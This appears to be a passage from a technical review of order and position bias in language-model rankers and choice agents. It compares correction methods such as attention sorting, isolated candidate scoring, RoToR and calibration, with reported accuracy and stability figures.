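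Tang, Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting does more than correct position bias. The first model's results can't settle this, because one uncorrected sort had already moved the gold document to slot 165 on average, leaving almost nothing to correct. The YaRN results are consistent with their conclusion, but also with a poor estimate of the bias. If the correction left the gold document far from the end, position could still explain the remaining gap, and the paper doesn't report where the document ended up for YaRN. Placing it last by hand would show how well YaRN performs when position is no longer a problem.

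The evidence is somewhat better on whether position is the sole cause of errors. For the first model, one sort recovered 22 points without removing any documents, so order had caused a large loss. After five sorts, the gold document was almost always last, and the model still missed 4.5% of the questions. Most of those misses need another explanation, though the scoring may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspected that having many irrelevant documents also dilutes attention. In their tests, removing the documents that received the least attention helped somewhat after one sort but hardly at all after several, so dilution probably wasn't a major cause of errors in their models.

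### Scoring candidates in isolation

Candidate order affects a Transformer's output through causal masking and position numbers. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes a ranker, InvariRank, that blocks both effects. Each candidate can attend to the instructions, the user's history and its own text, but not to other candidates. Position numbers also restart for each candidate, so if the instructions and history occupy positions 1 to 500, every candidate starts at 501.

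A candidate's score then depends only on the shared context and its own text, so changing the input order can't change the ranking, apart from rounding errors. In a test on lists of 25 films, the average Kendall tau correlation between rankings from different orders was 0.988 for InvariRank and 0.886 for a control, the same model with the same training but ordinary attention. InvariRank's nDCG@10 was lower, at 81.7 compared with 84.9 for the control. Across two models and two datasets, the loss was 1.8 to 4.6 points.

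Most of the stability comes from isolating the candidates. The correlation was 0.919 with isolation alone and 0.539 with shared position numbers alone. In *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, Amit (2026) found the same pattern in a model that chooses actions. Reordering the options changed 8.3% of the model's choices with ordinary attention, 3.8% with isolation alone, 12.2% with shared position numbers alone and 0.1% with both.

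Isolation didn't lower accuracy on the main test in any of Amit's three models. The effect on accuracy probably depends on how much a task requires comparing options. An isolated scorer can find the cheapest supplier by giving lower prices higher scores, but it can't find the second cheapest, because no supplier's score can depend on the other prices. InvariRank compares candidates' scores during training, but one candidate's text still can't affect another's score when the model is in use.

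Isolating the options from each other also removes effects that correcting for each option's position would miss. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) asked a model to name a cartoon character in a picture. Its answer changed from Mickey Mouse, the correct option, to Bugs Bunny when the three wrong options changed places, even though Mickey Mouse stayed second. Blocking attention between options reduced such changes but lowered average accuracy, so Cheng and colleagues trained the altered models to imitate the originals' answers, which recovered much of the lost accuracy.

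### Invariance with comparisons intact

*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) lets candidates attend to one another without making the result depend on input order. The method needs no training. It sorts the candidates by a fixed rule, such as alphabetically, and arranges them in a circle. The model then processes each candidate as if it came last, so every candidate can attend to all the others. With candidates A, B, C and D, for example, it processes B as the end of the sequence C, D, A, B. For any text after the list, such as the question, the model uses the sorted order A, B, C, D.

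Yoon and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' placement test with 30 documents. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 51.5% and 55.6%, depending on the gold document's slot, and RoToR raised this to between 59.0% and 59.5%. Removing the slot effect can't fully explain the gain, because RoToR scored higher than the original model in its best slot. Letting documents attend to each other in both directions may also have helped. An older method that isolated the documents without retraining scored 14.1% in every slot, so it removed the slot effect but was too inaccurate to be useful.

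RoToR mainly shifted Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy from the first position to later ones. The original model scored 73.1% with the gold document first and 52.5% to 58.6% with it in other positions, and averaged 57.7% overall. With RoToR, the model scored 57.0% with the gold document first and averaged 58.4%. A developer whose retriever usually puts the best document first would lose accuracy by switching to RoToR.

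Invariance is a disadvantage when order carries meaning, as it can in multi-hop questions and in exams, where an option such as "None of the above" makes sense only after the others. On the exam benchmark MMLU, RoToR lowered Llama's accuracy from 68.3% to 63.2% with the options in their original order. It also lowered the average over other orders from 65.5% to 62.8%, so some of the loss comes from altering the model. To address this, Yoon and colleagues run both the original model and the RoToR version and take the more confident answer, with a bonus for the original. Accuracy was then 68.5% in the original order but 65.1% with the options reversed, so most of the order sensitivity had returned.

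### Stable choices can still depend on slots

Sorting the candidates first makes any deterministic model's choices independent of input order. *DeciForm* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used sorting as a control for an isolated scorer. With ordinary attention, reordering changed 13.4% of one model's choices and 12.4% of the other's. Sorting and isolation each reduced both rates to zero. Isolation was 0.7 to 0.8 points more accurate than sorting, but each version had only one training run, so the difference may be due to chance.

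Sorting gives the advantage of slot 1 to the same candidate every time instead of removing it. A position-locked agent with an alphabetical sorter would always buy from the supplier whose name comes first, and its choices would look perfectly consistent in a test that shuffled the input. RoToR has a milder version of this problem, because the model still processes the question with the candidates in a fixed order. Reversing the alphabetical order lowered Llama's accuracy with 30 documents by one to two points.

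Treating every input slot equally doesn't guarantee stable choices, since random rankings would also do that. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested STELLA, a calibration method that gave films in every slot a similar chance of reaching the top five. Yet for Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between rankings from different input orders was only 0.12 with STELLA, compared with 0.64 without any correction. STELLA still put a relevant film in the top five most often, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the least stable method.

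The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it removes | Cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation self-consistency | Errors that vary between orders | 5 to 20 calls | Errors shared by most orders |
| Attention sorting | The disadvantage of a relevant document in a weak slot | One to five extra passes; access to attention | The model's slot bias |
| CapCal | Slot preference measured without content | One extra pass; access to probabilities | Slot effects that depend on content |
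| Sorting the input | Changes caused by input order | Almost nothing | A fixed advantage for some candidates |
| Isolated scoring | Almost all order dependence | Usually retraining | No comparison between candidates' texts |
| RoToR | Almost all dependence on input order | Changes to the model's attention code | Dependence on the sorting rule |

Du found that trying to save calls by aggregating only the queries that look unstable often wasn't worthwhile. In 7 of 12 settings, an alternative that needed no more calls did at least as well on both relevance and balance of exposure.

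### Correcting a system or a measurement

Correcting an agent for order effects suits a buyer who wants it to choose well regardless of list order. A researcher who wants to know how the existing agent chooses should leave it uncorrected, randomise the order of the options and include each option's position in the analysis, because a corrected agent's choices don't show what the original would have done.

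The earlier agent chose supplier A 98% of the time from slot 1 and 12% from slot 2, an average of 55%, and its underlying preference for A was 73%. If a developer builds a new agent that runs every choice ten times in each order and buys from the supplier with more wins, breaking ties at random, it will buy from A about 80% of the time. That is the right forecast of A's sales to the new agent, but it overstates both the original agent's sales on a shuffled page (55%) and its preference for A (73%). With more runs, the new agent's figure would approach 100%.

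A developer who installs a correction therefore has to measure the new agent's choices again.

Some corrections also make it impossible to observe the behaviour under study. An isolated scorer can't show the decoy effect that Valkanova and Yordanov found in hiring, because a third candidate can't change the relative scores of the other two. If a company replaced its hiring model with an isolated scorer and then found no decoy effect, that result wouldn't show whether decoys had influenced its earlier decisions.
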